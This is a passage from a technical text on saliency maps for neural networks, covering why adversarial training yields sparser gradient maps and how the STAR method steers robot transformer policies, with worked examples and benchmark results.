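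A small consistency loss would show that the network can estimate nearly the same Q-value with 95% of the input blacked out. Saturation can't hide this result, because it measures the effect of a large change. But a steady Q-value does not guarantee that the policy chooses the same action, because that choice could still depend on other pixels. The shape of the mask may also carry information. If the mask follows the outline of a leg, the network can infer the leg's position from the boundary between kept and deleted pixels, even if the kept pixels have no useful colours.

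The loss resembles the one Ismail and colleagues used for classifiers in 2021. They tested their maps by replacing the highest-ranked pixels of handwritten digits with the black background and measuring the drop in accuracy. With every gradient-based method they tried, accuracy fell faster for networks trained with their loss. This is decent evidence that the maps located pixels the new networks needed. However, the accuracy curve changed when they used the mean pixel value instead of black, or retrained the network afterwards. They warn that such tests may be unreliable unless we know what an uninformative pixel looks like, which is rarely obvious on a game screen.

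### Why adversarial training makes maps sparser

Adversarial training changes each training image, within a fixed limit, to increase the network's error as much as possible, then trains the network on the changed images. It doesn't use a saliency map, but researchers had noticed that the resulting classifiers have sparser gradient maps. Lunk and colleagues explain this by the kind of limit used.

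Adversarial training usually lets each pixel change by at most ε. The effects of the worst such change add up over all the pixels, as in the earlier example of many tiny gradients. If g is the gradient of an output, this change moves the output by about ε‖g‖₁, where the ℓ1 norm ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives. Training against such changes therefore acts like a penalty on that norm. If the limit instead applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, the penalty is ε‖g‖₂, where ‖g‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the gradient.

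A linear example shows why the first penalty removes weak pixels and the second does not. Suppose an object raises one pixel by 1 and another by 0.5, and the network must raise its output by 1 when the object appears. The weights must satisfy

w1 + 0.5·w2 = 1

The ℓ1 norm is smallest at (1, 0), which uses only the more informative pixel, and the Euclidean norm is smallest at (0.8, 0.4), which uses both. A network trained with the ℓ1 penalty would have a map with one bright pixel and one black one, while the Euclidean penalty would leave the less informative pixel grey.

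Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for two-class problems and ReLU networks with one hidden layer. As the training set and the network's width grow, and ε and the weight decay shrink at matched rates, the trained networks approach a classifier with the lowest achievable expected loss. If many classifiers share that loss, the networks approach one that minimises the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient plus a measure of the function's complexity. The proof does not cover deep networks, and it uses a variant of adversarial training that matches the usual form only for certain losses.

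They also tested deeper classifiers, training an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds and several values of ε. Even a small ε lowered the ℓ1 norm of the gradients and increased the number of derivatives below fixed thresholds, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed comparable. A 50-layer network on ImageNet behaved similarly. Few derivatives were exactly zero, but many more were close to it.

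Counting small derivatives can mislead, because shrinking the whole gradient makes all of them smaller without changing the map's shape. Lunk and colleagues therefore also used the Hoyer measure, which does not depend on scale:

(√d − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂) / (√d − 1)

Here d is the number of inputs. The measure is 0 if all derivatives have the same magnitude and 1 if only one is nonzero. It also rose with ε for the deep networks. As the theory predicts, neither training against changes limited by Euclidean length nor stronger weight decay raised it. This is good evidence that the sparsity comes from the limit on each pixel rather than from robustness in general.

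The effect can still be modest. In a network with one hidden layer, trained to tell frogs from ships, the Hoyer measure of sparsity rose from about 0.12 to 0.20. Independent Gaussian noise would also score about 0.20, so the measure can rise without a few clear features standing out in the map.

A saliency map can be clean even when the image contains no evidence for the output it explains. Lunk and colleagues took a photograph of a hummingbird and differentiated the scores for "goldfish" and "tennis ball". The adversarially trained networks gave sparser, more structured maps for these wrong classes too. For a policy, a clean map of the "left" logit would therefore be weak evidence that the observation supports going left.

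These experiments concern classifiers, so they do not show that adversarial training makes a policy's maps sparser. The first-order argument does suggest that it should. For a policy with two actions, let m be the difference between the logits and p the probability of the first action. A small change δ moves the action probabilities by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about ½p(1 − p)(∇m·δ)². If no pixel changes by more than ε, this is at most

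½ p(1 − p) ε² ‖∇m‖₁²

Training the policy to keep its probabilities steady under such changes would therefore also penalise an ℓ1 norm of the logit difference. The penalty would be weakest where the policy is most confident. But an agent collects its own training data, so a changed policy visits different screens, and the theorem does not account for this. Conversely, penalising the DIGR students' gradients seemed to make them more robust.

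### Steering a robot policy without retraining

All the methods so far require new training. In *STAR*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed how existing robot policies compute their actions without changing the weights. These policies are large transformers that take camera images, written instructions and the robot's position, and output a short sequence of movements. When the group covered the object named in the task, the effect on the network's internal state grew through the early and middle layers but shrank in the last ones. They suspected that information about the object was fading just before the network produced its actions.

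Each transformer layer k adds an update Δh_k to the internal state. In the last third of the layers, STAR replaces this update with a running average:

m_k = β·m_{k−1} + (1 − β)·Δh_k

so part of what earlier layers contributed carries over into later ones. For the policy π0.5, β varied between 0.25 and 0.55, with higher values while the arm was moving steadily and lower ones while it was turning or making fine adjustments.

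Measuring the gradients of such a policy raises a new problem. A game-playing network has one logit per action, but a robot's action is a list of continuous numbers, so one has to decide which single number to differentiate. Zhao and colleagues averaged the K actions in the sequence and projected the average onto its own direction:

u = (1/K) Σ_k a_k

s = u · stop(u/‖u‖)

As in the differentiable console, "stop" makes the backward pass treat its argument as a constant. This makes practically no difference here, because a unit vector can only change at right angles to itself, so the derivative of s with respect to a pixel equals that of ‖u‖. The map therefore shows changing which pixels would make the average movement larger or smaller.

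It does not show which pixels would turn it. Suppose u = (3, 4), which has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). Brightening one pixel changes u at a rate of (0.6, 0.8), and brightening another changes it at a rate of (0.8, −0.6). Both change the action by the same distance, but the derivatives of s are

0.6² + 0.8² = 1 and 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0

The second pixel would steer the arm sideways but stays black in the map, a serious omission when the task is to move towards the correct object. Averaging can also hide a movement forward followed by an equal movement back. One could differentiate each component of the action separately, which requires one backward pass per component, or choose a direction that fits the question, such as left versus right.

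The *target-object gradient score* is the share of the total gradient magnitude that falls on the object the robot should handle. Zhao and colleagues computed it for π0.5 on five versions of a benchmark called LIBERO-PRO, each of which varies the tasks in a different way. They plot the scores without printing the values. The average was higher with STAR in all five versions, and most comparisons on the same input also favoured STAR. The success rates follow a different pattern:

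| What the version changes | Success without STAR | Success with STAR |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the instruction | 92.8% | 92.6% |
| Appearance of objects | 66.2% | 67.0% |
| Starting positions | 9.2% | 7.2% |
| The task itself | 6.8% | 18.8% |
| Background and lighting | 65.8% | 65.0% |

With 500 episodes per version, differences of two percentage points or less could easily be chance. The share of the gradient on the target object rose in all five versions, but performance clearly improved only in the version with changed tasks. A higher share may be a side effect of steering that helps only when the robot would otherwise go for the wrong object.

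Zhao and colleagues also checked the gradient result by replacing the object's pixels with the image's average colour. The relative change in the internal state at layer 18 was 0.056 without STAR and 0.087 with it, an increase of 55%. As controls, they masked the same number of scattered pixels, or a background rectangle of similar size. Masking the object had 1.81 times the effect of the stronger control without STAR and 1.98 times with it.

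Dividing the object scores by these ratios gives control scores of about 0.031 and 0.044, so sensitivity to irrelevant masking also rose, by about 42%. STAR seems to make the late layers more sensitive to the image in general, with a smaller additional preference for the object. The measure is also relative to the size of the internal state, so it would rise if the running average made that state smaller.

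The masking check avoids reducing an action to one number, but it measures only the effect on the internal state. Covering the object and measuring the size and direction of the change in the planned movement would test the gradient map more directly. In a trial where a real robot had to put a pear in a bowl, π0.5 succeeded in 17 of 40 attempts without STAR and 19 of 40 with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.
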